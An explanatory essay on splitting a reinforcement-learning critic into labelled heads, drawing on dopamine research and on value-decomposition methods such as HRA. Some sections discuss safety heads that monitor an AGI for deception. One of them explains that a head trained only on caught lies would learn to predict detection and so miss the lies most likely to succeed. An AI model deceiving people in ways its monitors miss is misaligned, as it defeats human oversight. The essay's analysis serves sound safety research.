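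Daw, Engelhard and colleagues suggest that different dopamine neurons receive different parts of the same value. Suppose the dog's value of 7 for the hallway is made up of 4 for the smell of dinner and 3 for the sound of its owner's voice. One dopamine neuron gets the part based on the smell and another the part based on the voice, so they respond to different things. But both parts predict the total reward. The smell may count for so much because the owner always makes a fuss of the dog at dinnertime. Even if the first neuron were accurately labelled "smell of dinner", it would be wrong to conclude from the label that the dog was after food.

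On this view, the errors of all the neurons add up to the ordinary error of a single critic. Every neuron receives the same reward signal, which explains why they responded alike to the water. The researchers trained an artificial network with one value output on a version of the maze and split its error into 64 parts according to the network's internal features. These parts varied in much the same way as the neurons' responses.

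They also found that neurons in the mice that responded to towers on the left responded more strongly when the left already had more towers. The tower looked the same either way, but it made a reward more likely only when it confirmed the mouse's choice, so the neurons were signalling a change in expected reward and not just the sight of a tower. Dopamine neurons supplying another part of the striatum also respond to visual stimuli, as the model predicts, though *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) acknowledges that those responses could come from a visual area in the midbrain instead.

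Anatomy also supports the position of Daw and his colleagues. The fibres of a single dopamine neuron branch through about a cubic millimetre of striatum, and the dopamine spreads beyond them. A brain wired like this could send one error to the tail of the striatum and another to the nucleus accumbens, but it would have difficulty sending a separate error to each of hundreds of neighbouring predictors. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023) partly answers this argument by showing that, in a simplified model, even broad and unspecific wiring could carry a usable error with many components. Nobody has shown that the striatum uses such an error.

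Another result fits neither theory neatly. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in two regions of the striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting the cues before the cues had any value, and later tracked errors in predicting reward in the same regions. The brain may therefore use dopamine to learn many predictions unrelated to any innate signal, and these predictions would have no ready-made label.

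### A common currency

There is good evidence that animals compare food, company and safety on a single scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex during multicomponent economic choice* (2021) describes recordings from monkeys choosing between combinations of drinks. Of 272 neurons that responded during the task, 98 tracked the value of the chosen combination. In 82 of those 98, the response changed after the monkeys had drunk their fill of particular drinks.

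Dopamine seems to signal safety as well as reward. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (2025), a review, notes that dopamine rises in several of the same regions when an animal avoids a threat more successfully than it expected and when it gets an unexpectedly good reward.

A brain with separate critics can still use a common currency. Byrnes's design does, because the agent adds up the outputs of its heads before it chooses. The disagreement is about whether the brain adds up rewards before or after it learns from them, and a neuron that tracks the total could exist in either case.

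Experiments on blocking test this more directly. An animal that already expects food after a light will learn little about a tone that researchers add to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In some experiments, blocking still occurs when researchers replace the original outcome with a different one that is about equally good or bad. If the brain learned only from separate errors, the new outcome would produce an error in its own critic, and the animal should learn about the tone. Daw and his colleagues count this in favour of a single error. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, because he proposes that the brain also has a large system that learns only the total.

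### Telling the two apart

Swapping equally valued rewards could distinguish the theories. Suppose a monkey values a portion of juice and a portion of banana at 5 each, and a picture that has always predicted juice is followed by banana instead. With separate heads, the juice error is −5 and the food error is +5, so one group of dopamine neurons should fire less while another fires more. With a single value, the error is 0 even if the neurons have varied inputs, because every neuron would receive the same reward of 5 as before.

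The two groups of neurons would have to change their activity in opposite directions. A general burst would not be enough, because the results of Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons may respond to any surprise. Researchers could then silence the juice neurons while the monkey learned about new pictures. If these neurons train a separate head, the monkey should fail to learn which pictures mean juice but still learn which ones mean banana.

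Neither of the main recordings settles the question. The monkey in Lak's experiment received two kinds of reward, but Millidge and colleagues analysed the response to the pictures. Daw's model could explain the differences in that response if some inputs to the dopamine neurons represented "banana is coming". The mice in the maze showed similar responses to the reward itself, but that reward was always water. Evidence from the tail of the striatum makes it likely that mammals have at least a few broad channels with different training signals. The idea that they have hundreds of narrow ones, each with its own label, is still a guess.

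Engineers can build separate heads whether or not the brain has them, because software can send each error only to the head it belongs to. The question matters more to someone who hopes to get readable heads just by copying the brain. If the brain computes only one value from varied inputs, a faithful copy would have a critic whose parts responded to smells, voices and towers, and its designers would have to add the labelled heads themselves.

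## Which signals can give a head a reliable label

An engineer can know exactly which signal trains a head and still misread the head, because a label conflates the signal, its usual cause, and the word people use for it. Suppose the dog's food head learns from sweet-taste receptors on its tongue. The signal is the receptors' activity, its usual cause is sugar, and the engineer has labeled the head "food". The three usually match, but if the dog licks up a spilled diet drink, the sweetener activates the receptors without any sugar, and the label "food" becomes misleading.

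The argument's first premise was that the designer knows what each training signal means. This requires the label to fit the signal in every situation the agent may encounter, including those it brings about itself. An agent rewarded by a signal has a reason to look for the easiest way to trigger it.

### Sweetness and food

In *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the shape of the receptor with and without artificial sweeteners. Part of the receptor opens and closes like a clamshell, and it is open at 112 degrees when empty. Sucralose, a modified form of table sugar, closed it to 103 degrees. So did advantame, a relative of aspartame whose structure is very different from sucralose's. The researchers think natural sugars probably fit into the receptor much as sucralose does.

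A head that learned only from the sweet taste receptor would give a high reading for a diet drink. This reading would be right if the head's label was "sweet taste", but wrong if it was "food".

Animals also have a second signal, which comes from the gut. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, mice come to prefer sugar to an equally sweet sweetener within 48 hours. Even mice without sweet-taste receptors can learn to prefer sugar, as *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* notes, so the tongue can't be the only source of information. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht et al., 2022) traces the preference to cells in the lining of the mouse's upper intestine, which pass signals to the brain through the vagus nerve. Some of these cells responded to both glucose and sucralose, but sugar made them release the chemical messenger glutamate,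 while sweetener acted through a different messenger.

An accurate label for the sugar signal would be something like "glucose transporter active in the gut" rather than "calories". The vagus nerve responded even to an artificial molecule that enters gut cells the way glucose does but that they cannot break down for energy. It did not respond to fructose, which contains calories.

People may have a similar second signal. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* describes an experiment in which volunteers could not tell sucrose from sucralose, yet only sucrose activated the midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons. Researchers know less about how much such signals matter in daily life. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the animal experiments don't show what determines children's food choices.

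The two signals also have separate effects on behaviour. When researchers silenced the pathway from the gut, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar, but they still liked sweet things. Separate heads for the tongue and the gut would show which signal an animal was after, whereas a single head labelled "food" would not.

### Pain and the expectation of pain

Pain signals can also mislead, even though the skin has nerve endings that respond to dangerous heat and pressure. Chilli peppers, for example, set off heat sensors without burning anything. A larger difficulty is that the pain a person feels also depends on what they expect. Necka, Akintola and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, point to evidence from clinical trials, laboratory experiments and brain scans that both placebo treatments and cues predicting pain change how much something hurts.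 Expectations can reduce pain or increase it. Crawford, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Forebrain networks driving brainstem pain modulatory circuits during nocebo hyperalgesia* that merely telling patients they may feel more pain can increase it.

*Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* reports on brain scans of 392 people who received a placebo. They had learned to expect relief from painful heat, and they reported less pain from both heat and pressure. The brain activity that researchers associate with signals from the body's damage sensors did not fall, but activity in regions related to motivation and value changed. Scans are an indirect measure, but the result suggests that the word "pain" covers both the signals from the sensors and the brain's wider assessment of how bad things are.

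If the wider assessment trains the head, expecting pain can help produce the pain that confirms the expectation, and a high reading may reflect the agent's beliefs more than any injury. Crawford and colleagues studied how networks in the forebrain drive pain circuits in the brainstem, which is part of what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. Learned expectations therefore seem to reach the innate circuitry that would supply the training signal. A robot's designer can avoid the problem by connecting the head directly to a heat sensor, before anything learned can alter the signal, and labelling the head "heat on the arm".

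### Approval without a sensor

No sense organ responds to approval, so innate circuitry would have to infer it from simple cues or from things the animal has learned. A swindler's smile can look the same as a friend's, and an admiring letter conveys approval without any facial expression.

A simple innate cue can help an infant learn more complex concepts. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant starts with an innate detector for one thing making another move. The mover is often a hand, so the infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at their hands, so the infant can then use hands to learn to work out where someone is looking.

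Simple cues can also produce wrong labels. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post in Byrnes's series, discusses goslings, which become attached to a conspicuous object 13 to 16 hours after hatching and then follow it around. The object is almost always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a head called MOMMY during those three hours, after which the head permanently stops learning. If a gosling saw a boot during that time, the head labeled MOMMY would be an excellent boot detector.

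Byrnes gives his fullest account of approval in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, revised May 2026). The account starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people, which switch on a signal meaning roughly "another person". These detectors are imperfect, as an innate spider detector would be if it reacted to some centipedes and missed a motionless spider. A head learns to predict the signal, so the signal also comes on when someone thinks of a friend who isn't there.

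The next step is to work out what the other person feels. Suppose Byrnes has a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One of his heads has learned that meeting her is stressful, so it gives a high reading whenever she approaches. Another has learned to predict his stress from his own bodily feelings. When Zoe walks in, innate circuitry draws his attention from his body to her for a fraction of a second. During that time, his cortex represents the feeling he associates with her, so the second head responds if she seems stressed. Both heads learned from the same signal, so a designer who named heads after their training signals would label both "stress", even though the first responds to Byrnes's own stress and the second can respond to Zoe's.

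A similar head can register that Zoe seems pleased. Her pleasure brings Byrnes reward if his innate circuitry treats her as a friend, and her displeasure brings him reward if it treats her as an enemy. The circuit responds strongly to eye contact, and when Zoe looks him in the eye she is usually thinking about him. Much of the reward from her pleasure therefore comes when she is pleased with him in particular, so he comes to want her approval even though he has no innate signal for it.

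The most accurate short label for this signal might be "a friend seems to feel good". The same circuit also makes people sympathetic, so a head trained on it might respond both to a plan to impress Zoe and to a plan to do her an anonymous favour. Byrnes had previously treated the wish to be liked as a separate innate drive. In June 2026 he told readers of *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an older post on the subject, that very little of it still seemed worth reading. Anyone who had labelled a head based on his earlier account would now have to relabel it.

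He is confident about the innate detectors and the heads that learn from them, but he calls his examples of particular social instincts "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would sort people into friends and enemies.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, sets out the main objection to innate signals of this kind in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). The genome can build a detector for cute faces because the nerve fibres from the eye are always in the same place. It can't build one for the thought that somebody has higher status because that thought, like the concept of candy, has no location fixed in advance. Turner argues that the genome also can't rely on the concept of a person forming in the same position relative to the areas for edges and shapes, since these areas develop very differently in people born blind.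 A circuit wired to that position would miss the concept in blind people, who would then lack whatever concern for others depended on the circuit. He put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

One reply to Turner was that the old innate circuits came first and that newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting them. Learned concepts would then become linked to the right circuits. For instance, imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off ancient fear responses. Turner agreed he should have discussed this, but wanted evidence that this process gives the genome meaningful access to abstract ideas.

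Songbirds show that an innate signal can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises the song of an older bird, its tutor, and then practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. The genome doesn't contain the song, but "matches the tutor's song" is still an accurate label, because evolution only had to provide a way to compare a sound with a stored one.

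Byrnes agrees with Turner about the problem, but his solution works only for feelings. His stress head can respond to Zoe's stress because stress already has an innate signal. The Steering Subsystem cannot use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, because there is no innate signal for saxophones. If he is right, innate social signals can have labels like "someone seems happy", while "status" and "respect" are people's names for what those signals eventually lead to.

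### Signals that programmers choose

Engineers have more freedom than evolution because they can train a head on anything a program can measure. The charge left in a robot's battery is easy to measure and name. Other quantities are much harder, and one reader of Byrnes's series asked how anyone would set up a circuit for deception.

Byrnes would leave the heads for goosebumps and sugar out of an AGI and include three other kinds. Safety heads would assess whether a thought involves being helpful, deceiving someone or tampering with the AGI's own learning. Task heads would assess whether a thought will lead to a result such as a better solar panel. Monitoring-only heads would show programmers what a thought is about, without affecting reward or decisions. He suggests 30,000 of these, one for every word in the dictionary. He thinks they might add as little as 1% to the computation, but says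 he doesn't know.

He thinks simply adding up the scores from the safety and task heads would probably be a bad idea, because an extremely high score on one safety head could make up for catastrophic scores on all the others. He would limit how much any one head can contribute, or set a minimum score for each.

Few of these heads could learn from a sensor, so people would have to supply the training signals. Byrnes imagines an AGI watching YouTube while people mark when each head should be active. Engineers would turn off the videos and freeze the heads before the AGI starts work, though the AGI might occasionally need to watch more as its world-model grows.

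The signal here is a human label, so it depends on what the labeller noticed and believed. If the people labelling a video believe a lie in it, they train the head to treat the lie as honest. Labels for simple topics are safer, because people seldom disagree about whether there is a dog on the screen, and a thought about a dog has something to do with dogs no matter who is thinking it.

### Alice's lies and the AGI's own

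With conduct, it matters who is acting. Suppose a character called Alice deceives another character in one of the videos, and the labellers mark the scene for the deception head. The engineers want the head to respond when the AGI considers deceiving someone, but the AGI has only watched Alice do it. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem.

He would congratulate someone who told him that their AGI disliked being deceptive, but if they said that it disliked people being deceptive, he would urge them to shut it down before it escaped human control and killed everyone. That second AGI would have a reason to use any means it could find to stop people from lying. Someone reading the heads would face the same ambiguity, because a head that responded to deception by anyone might give a high reading both for a plan to swindle a customer and for a plan to expose a swindler.

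Some of the lesson might carry over from Alice to the AGI. Byrnes thinks a head that has learned to predict his own cringe when someone punches him in the stomach also responds, more weakly, when he sees someone else punched, because the two thoughts share some neurons. The AGI's head would have to generalise in the other direction, from someone else to itself, and a weak response would be of little use for catching deception.

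People seem able to turn observations of others into wishes about themselves. Someone whose friends all wear green lipstick may start to want it too. Byrnes hopes that research on social instincts will explain how this happens, but he has no solution yet. Engineers might also find out how an AGI represents itself and adjust its thoughts directly. One commenter pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause an AI during training and change it.

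The alternative is to let the AGI act and label what it does. This no longer involves Alice, but the actions might be dangerous, and people can label only the lies they discover. Even if they catch every lie, the labels fit both "said something dishonest" and "was caught saying something dishonest", and if they miss some, the labels fit the second better. Suppose the AGI tells 100 lies and people catch 80. A head that responds to every lie would disagree with the labels 20 times, while a head that responds only to the lies people will catch would always match them. More training would make the head better at predicting which lies people will catch, so its readings would be lowest for the lies most likely to succeed.

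Byrnes thinks it might be good enough if the AGI wanted both to be honest and to avoid getting caught, but he still finds the approach worrying. Engineers could also stage tasks in which they know the truth, such as hiding a ball, asking the AGI where it is and having a program check the answer. The program would catch every false answer but would also penalise honest mistakes, so the accurate label would be "false answer" rather than "lie".

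### Motives without a head

A list of accurate labels can still leave a motive out. Suppose the dog also gets reward for exploring, but the engineer has given it heads only for food and praise. A critic trained on the total reward might give 9 to a plan to dig under the fence, while the food head gives 1 and the praise head 0. The engineer can tell from the remaining 8 that something is missing, but not what it is. She can prevent the gap by checking the list of heads against the reward function she wrote.

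That check doesn't help with motives the agent learns. Money has no innate signal. People learn to value it because it leads to food, warmth and company, so a plan to get rich would raise the readings on the heads for those things. Likewise, an AGI that had learned to seek influence in order to design solar panels would get a high reading on its solar-panel head. It would have no head labelled "influence" unless an engineer had added one.

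The wish for approval is itself a motive of this kind if Byrnes's account is right. He attributes much of people's pride, status-seeking and norm-following to the same innate circuit. The same head could give a high reading when someone whose friends admire honesty tells the truth and when someone whose friends admire ruthlessness commits a betrayal.

Monitoring-only heads would narrow the gap. If the head for "influence" gave a high reading alongside the one for solar panels, an engineer would know where to look, but not whether the AGI was seeking influence or avoiding it. But a dictionary contains only concepts people already have, and Byrnes expects an AGI to need concepts that people can't read. John Wentworth, who studies how minds form concepts, replied that people should be able to understand an AI's new concepts once they encounter them, as someone from a desert tribe could understand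 snow. Even so, people can't train a head for a concept until they know it exists.

The first premise is safest for quantities that a sensor or program measures directly, provided the designer names the head after the measurement. It is also reasonable for simple topics that people can recognise in a video. Nobody has yet found a training signal that matches the word "approval", "honesty" or "helpfulness". An engineer could still label heads trained on the available signals truthfully, but the labels would have to be closer to "a friend seems pleased" or "someone noticed a lie".

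## What the number on a critic head predicts

Suppose an engineer knows that a head labelled "pain" learned only from a heat sensor, and the head outputs −8 for one plan. That number is a forecast, and the amount of pain ahead depends on what the agent does after it starts the plan. The number also depends on whether the engineer trained the head to predict all future pain or only the next burn. Two heads with the same label and training signal can therefore give different numbers for the same plan without either being wrong.

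### Why the heads add up

On the dog's first walk to the kitchen, the errors of its two heads added up to the error of a single critic. The finished values add up too, under conditions that MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) set out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They start with a reward that is a weighted sum of components:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₙRₙ(s, a)

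Here s is the state, a is the action and n is the number of components. R₁ might be food and R₂ pain, which takes negative values. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on determine how much each component counts.

Written out for an agent that keeps following its policy, the Q-value of an action is:

Q(s, a) = E[R(now) + γR(one step later) + γ²R(two steps later) + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is the discount factor. Each component also has its own Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), which has the same definition except that it counts only the component Rᵢ. The result is:

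Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

We can prove this by replacing every R in the second formula with the weighted sum from the first, then grouping the terms by signal. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages (linearity of expectation), so we can average each group separately. By definition, the food group's average is w₁Q₁, the pain group's is w₂Q₂, and so on.

The rule holds even when the components are connected. Suppose a roast is worth 10 in food, but half the time the stove is hot and the dog also gets a burn worth −8. The total is 2 when the stove is hot and 10 when it isn't, which averages 6. The food head should predict 10 and the pain head −4, which also add up to 6.

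The proof holds only if all the heads use the same discount factor and policy, and every part of the reward has a head. Some parts are easy to overlook. When MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, they had to give this bonus its own head. Otherwise the other heads' predictions would not have added up to the value the agent was maximising.

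The weights are applied outside the Q-values, so each head predicts its raw signal, and an observer has to multiply that prediction by the weight to get the head's contribution to the composite value. If pain has a weight of 0.1, a reading of −8 on the pain head lowers the composite value by only 0.8.

The identity holds for true values, which trained heads only approximate. If the true values for the roast are 10 and −8, heads that output 12 and −10 still give the correct total of 2. An agent can therefore make good decisions even when its heads split the total incorrectly.

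### Heads trained on different policies

The requirement that all heads use the same policy is the easiest to break. Suppose the dog stands between two rooms. In the left room there is a roast on a very hot stove. The dog can eat it, for 10 in food and −8 in pain, or leave and get nothing. In the right room there is a biscuit worth 5. Once in the left room, the dog would eat, because 2 is better than 0. The table leaves discounting aside and compares two ways of training the heads:

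| | Food head | Pain head | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, heads trained on what the dog will do | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Right, heads trained on what the dog will do | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Left, each head trained on its own best next step | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, each head trained on its own best next step | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With the first kind of training, the dog goes right and gets 5. Running Q-learning separately for each head gives the second kind, because Q-learning updates an estimate with the value of the best action in the next state. In the left room, the best action is eating for the food head and leaving for the pain head. The total of 10 combines the food the dog gets by eating with the pain it avoids by leaving, but the dog can't have both.

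The dog therefore goes left. Inside the room, the heads score the two actions directly and correctly, so the dog eats, burns itself and nets 2. An engineer watching the pain head as the dog chose a room would have seen a reading of 0 just before a burn of −8. More training wouldn't help, because 0 is the correct forecast for a dog that cares only about pain.

The composite value can therefore be too high but never too low, because letting each head pick its own best action gives at least as large a total as making them share one. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can paralyse an agent. In the hallway example, suppose the dog can have either food worth 7 in the kitchen or praise worth 7 for the slippers, but not both. With a discount factor of 0.9, going for either one scores 7. Staying put scores 12.6, because the food head predicts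 food one step later, worth 6.3, and the praise head predicts praise one step later, also worth 6.3. The scores are the same at the next step, so the dog never moves.

The dog's situation resembles the old puzzle of the donkey that starves between food and water because it can't choose, except that the donkey's options are equally good and a coin toss would save it. The dog would stay in the hallway even if the praise were worth only 5, because waiting would score 10.8.

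Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and produced one in a maze game with fruit and two ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, their agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. But that factor reduces a reward ten steps away to about a ten-thousandth of its size, so the heads hardly respond to anything distant.

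Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found a similar case by looking at the heads in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Their agent moved around a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. It reached the square directly below the treasure, then pushed against the wall beside that square until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The gold head predicted extra gold for every action that kept the game going, because an agent that cared only about gold could still fetch some from among the cliffs, though the real agent was never going to do so.

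### Two early designs

Russell and Zimdars described the remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). They built an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function. For every possible action, each subagent sends its Q-value to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Sending values works better than sending recommendations, because a recommendation to avoid the stove doesn't show whether the penalty for a burn is 1 or 100.

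Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole behaves suboptimally if its subagents use Q-learning, but reaches the best overall policy if they use Sarsa. Sarsa is a temporal-difference method that updates an estimate with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. In the two-room example, the pain subagent would therefore learn that the dog eats the roast, and its value for the left room would be −8.

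The design that made separate heads popular went back to having each head learn separately. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues at Microsoft Maluuba described it in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They wanted agents to learn faster and were not trying to explain the agents' behavior. They reasoned that a single value for a whole game depends on everything on the screen, whereas the value of one piece of fruit depends mostly on where the fruit and the player are, so a head for that fruit has much less to learn. The agent adds up the heads' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

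"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" tests two ways of training the heads. The first trains each head separately with Q-learning, and the paper acknowledges that the resulting sum generally doesn't lead to the best policy. The second trains every head to predict what would happen if the agent moved at random. Because the heads then all evaluate the same policy, their predictions add up exactly, but the total is the value of moving at random.

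In a test on a grid of 100 squares, the agent had to collect five pieces of fruit scattered over ten possible places. The researchers gave each place its own head. The agent learned better than a standard one with the same network, and it did best when the heads predicted the reward it would get by moving at random. This surprised the researchers, and their explanation was that very different values can lead to the same choices, and some values are much easier to learn.

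In the two-room example, a dog that acted at random would eat the roast half the time, so the heads would output 5 and −4 for the left room. The composite value would be 1, compared with 5 for the right room, so the dog would correctly go right. But neither output would be a good forecast of what this dog would experience if it went left.

The best-known result came from the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues gave every pellet, ghost and fruit its own head, and the agent learned nearly 1,800 small value functions, one for each place it might try to reach. It scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. When the games began from varied positions, the agent scored 23,770 and the human scored 15,375. The researchers also gave the agent considerable knowledge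 of the game, including the positions of the objects. A standard algorithm that was also given the objects' positions scored only 2,423, so that information alone can't explain the result. In a final experiment, the agent memorised the moves that had got it through each level and reached 999,990, the highest score the game can register.

Those heads also predicted what would happen if the player moved randomly. The head for a ghost gave a bad reading in any corridor where a randomly moving player might bump into the ghost, even if the agent could easily walk away. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent with such heads would refuse to cross a bridge, because someone taking random steps would fall off.

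Good scores are therefore not evidence that the readings are accurate forecasts. Participants in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* also saw readings, shown as bars, from heads that learned separately. The agents updated each head using that head's own best action, so the bars could overstate the reward the agent would get.

### Training every head on the agent's choice

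Fixing this takes one change to the update rule. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the two versions. In both, each head moves its estimate towards its own signal plus the discounted value of a next action. The Hybrid Reward Architecture uses the next action with the highest value on that head, while the newer method uses the one with the highest sum over all the heads.

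Juozapaitis and colleagues adopted the newer rule because they wanted the readings to explain the agent. They proved that when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each head converges to the amount of its own signal that the best overall policy will bring. In the grid with the treasure, heads trained this way ended up with almost no error, while the errors of separately trained heads stayed large.

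Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same rule but warn that a single head's value does not represent anything meaningful by itself, such as the expected amount of its signal, and that the heads become meaningful only when added together. That seems too strong, given the proof. Once learning has settled, a head's value is the amount of its signal that the agent will get on average, though not the most it could get.

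They are right in one situation, when two options tie. The kitchen and the slippers are both worth 7 to the dog in the hallway. On the garden path to the hallway, the composite value is 7 whichever the dog will choose, again leaving discounting aside. But the food head should read 7 if the dog will choose the kitchen and 0 if it will choose the slippers. Different splits can give the same best total, so the split can change from day to day while the dog remains exactly as well off.

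Sarsa also avoids separate learning, but its forecasts include the random actions an agent sometimes tries during training. If the dog acts at random one time in ten, it eats the roast 95% of the time, and the heads read 9.5 and −7.6. Once training ends and the dog stops acting at random, the correct readings are 10 and −8. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that reducing the random actions during training doesn't solve this problem, because the heads must also be trained on actions the agent doesn't prefer.

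Actor-critic agents fit the identity because their critic estimates the value of the actor's current policy. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a version for robots, with a separate value for each reward component and a policy that learns from all of them.

A small mistake in combining critics can make the head values inconsistent with the total. Soft actor-critic keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because learned values tend to be too high. Suppose one critic gives the roast 10 for food and −9 for pain, a total of 1, and the other gives 8 and −6, a total of 2. Taking the lower number for each head produces 8 and −9, a total of −1, which neither critic estimated. MacGlashan and colleagues got better results by taking all the head values from whichever critic had the lower total.

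A head also needs enough information to predict what the whole agent will do. Designers often give each head only the information relevant to its own signal, because this speeds up learning. But a food head with no information about the stove can't predict whether the heat will deter the dog. Laroche and colleagues proved that training on the agent's real choice leads to the best policy when every head receives all the information. They have no such guarantee when heads receive less, although learning converged in all their experiments.

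Accurate heads also predict outcomes only under the policy they learned from, which matters for Byrnes's hope of controlling an agent by dropping a component from the sum. If the engineer sets the weight on food to zero, the left room immediately scores −8. But a dog that no longer cared about food would enter that room and leave without getting burned, so the correct value is now 0. The evaluations change at once, as Byrnes expected, but they are based on the dog's old behavior until the heads have relearned. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when the weights are unknown or may change, an agent can instead learn a set of policies, each the best for different weights.

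### All the signals to come, or only the next

Almost all research on reinforcement learning trains a value to predict the sum of future signals. Byrnes suspects that brains do something closer to predicting the next true signal, whenever it arrives. He calls the two versions "summation" and "switch". Without discounting, they differ in the target towards which a head moves its estimate:

- Summation: the signal now + the next estimate.
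- Switch: the next estimate most of the time, but the signal alone whenever the innate circuitry supplies one.

He illustrates the switch with a worm-like animal digging in the seabed. One of its critic heads predicts how much digestive enzyme it will need. Most of the time, the innate circuitry defers to the head, releasing whatever amount it predicts and treating that amount as correct. If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, the circuitry overrides the head and releases more. If enzyme has been flowing for a long time and no food has come, it overrides the head and releases less.

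As long as the circuitry defers to the head and nothing around the animal changes, the head's output is also its target, so the error is zero and the head learns nothing. It learns when the circuitry overrides it, and it settles at a level where upward and downward corrections balance. When the situation changes, the newer prediction becomes the target for the slightly older one. This lets the animal start making enzyme before it eats, for the same reason that the hallway gets its value from the kitchen.

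Byrnes sees a human example in a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that the innate circuitry kept accepting the heads' prediction of danger until it overrode the prediction because nothing was happening, and that the override corrected the heads.

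The same reading means different things in the two versions. Suppose the owner gives the dog three biscuits during an afternoon, each worth 2. A summation head reads 6 before the first biscuit, 4 before the second and 2 before the third. A switch head reads 2 every time, so you can't tell from it how much food is coming in total. Byrnes thinks his memory of pain works more like a switch head. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad to him as one that hurts for 20. The two versions give the same reading when there is only one signal, as in a game of Go that ends in a win or a loss.

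When a head predicts the sum of its signal over time, its reading can be high just because the signal is frequent. In the Pac-Man experiment in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a normal pill brought a reward of 1, a power pill 5 and a blue ghost at least 20. The agent that weighted these rewards equally still concentrated on normal pills, because the maze was full of them. A high reading on the normal-pill head would therefore not show that the agent valued each pill highly, since a normal pill brought the smallest reward of the three.

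With the switch, the outputs of separate heads also may not add up to the output of a single head trained on the total. Suppose the roast tastes good at once and the burn starts to hurt a moment later. Separate food and pain heads would output 10 and −8, which sum to 2. A single switch head trained on the total would output 10, because the taste is the next signal to arrive. The two results could agree if the innate circuitry's response to the taste also reflected the coming burn, and Byrnes notes that each version can reproduce the other's results if the reward can depend on the predicted value. An engineer who copied the switch without that adjustment could not treat the heads as shares of a total. A switch head's errors may also last longer between overrides, because it learns from its own output most of the time.

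### What the agent expects and what it is after

A high reading on the food head means that the agent expects food, which is not the same as acting in order to get it. Suppose the dog's owner fills its bowl at six o'clock every evening. At five, the dog can fetch the slippers or lie on the sofa:

| | Food head | Praise head | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the slippers | 10 | 7 | 17 |
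| Lie on the sofa | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The food head has the highest reading for fetching the slippers, but the dog isn't fetching them for food, since it will get dinner anyway. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the same situation, in which a component contributes a large value that is nearly the same for every action. Removing it would barely change the agent's choice, so it scores low on their measure of influence.

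Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore explain a choice by subtracting the readings for one action from the readings for another. Here the difference is 0 for food and 7 for praise, which correctly identifies praise as the reason. But the reason depends on which actions are compared. Suppose the dog could also reach the slippers through a bramble hedge, with readings of 10 for food, 7 for praise and −3 for pain. Compared with that route, the dog takes the hallway to avoid pain. Both explanations are true, because praise explains why the dog fetches the slippers at all, and avoiding pain explains why it goes through the hallway.

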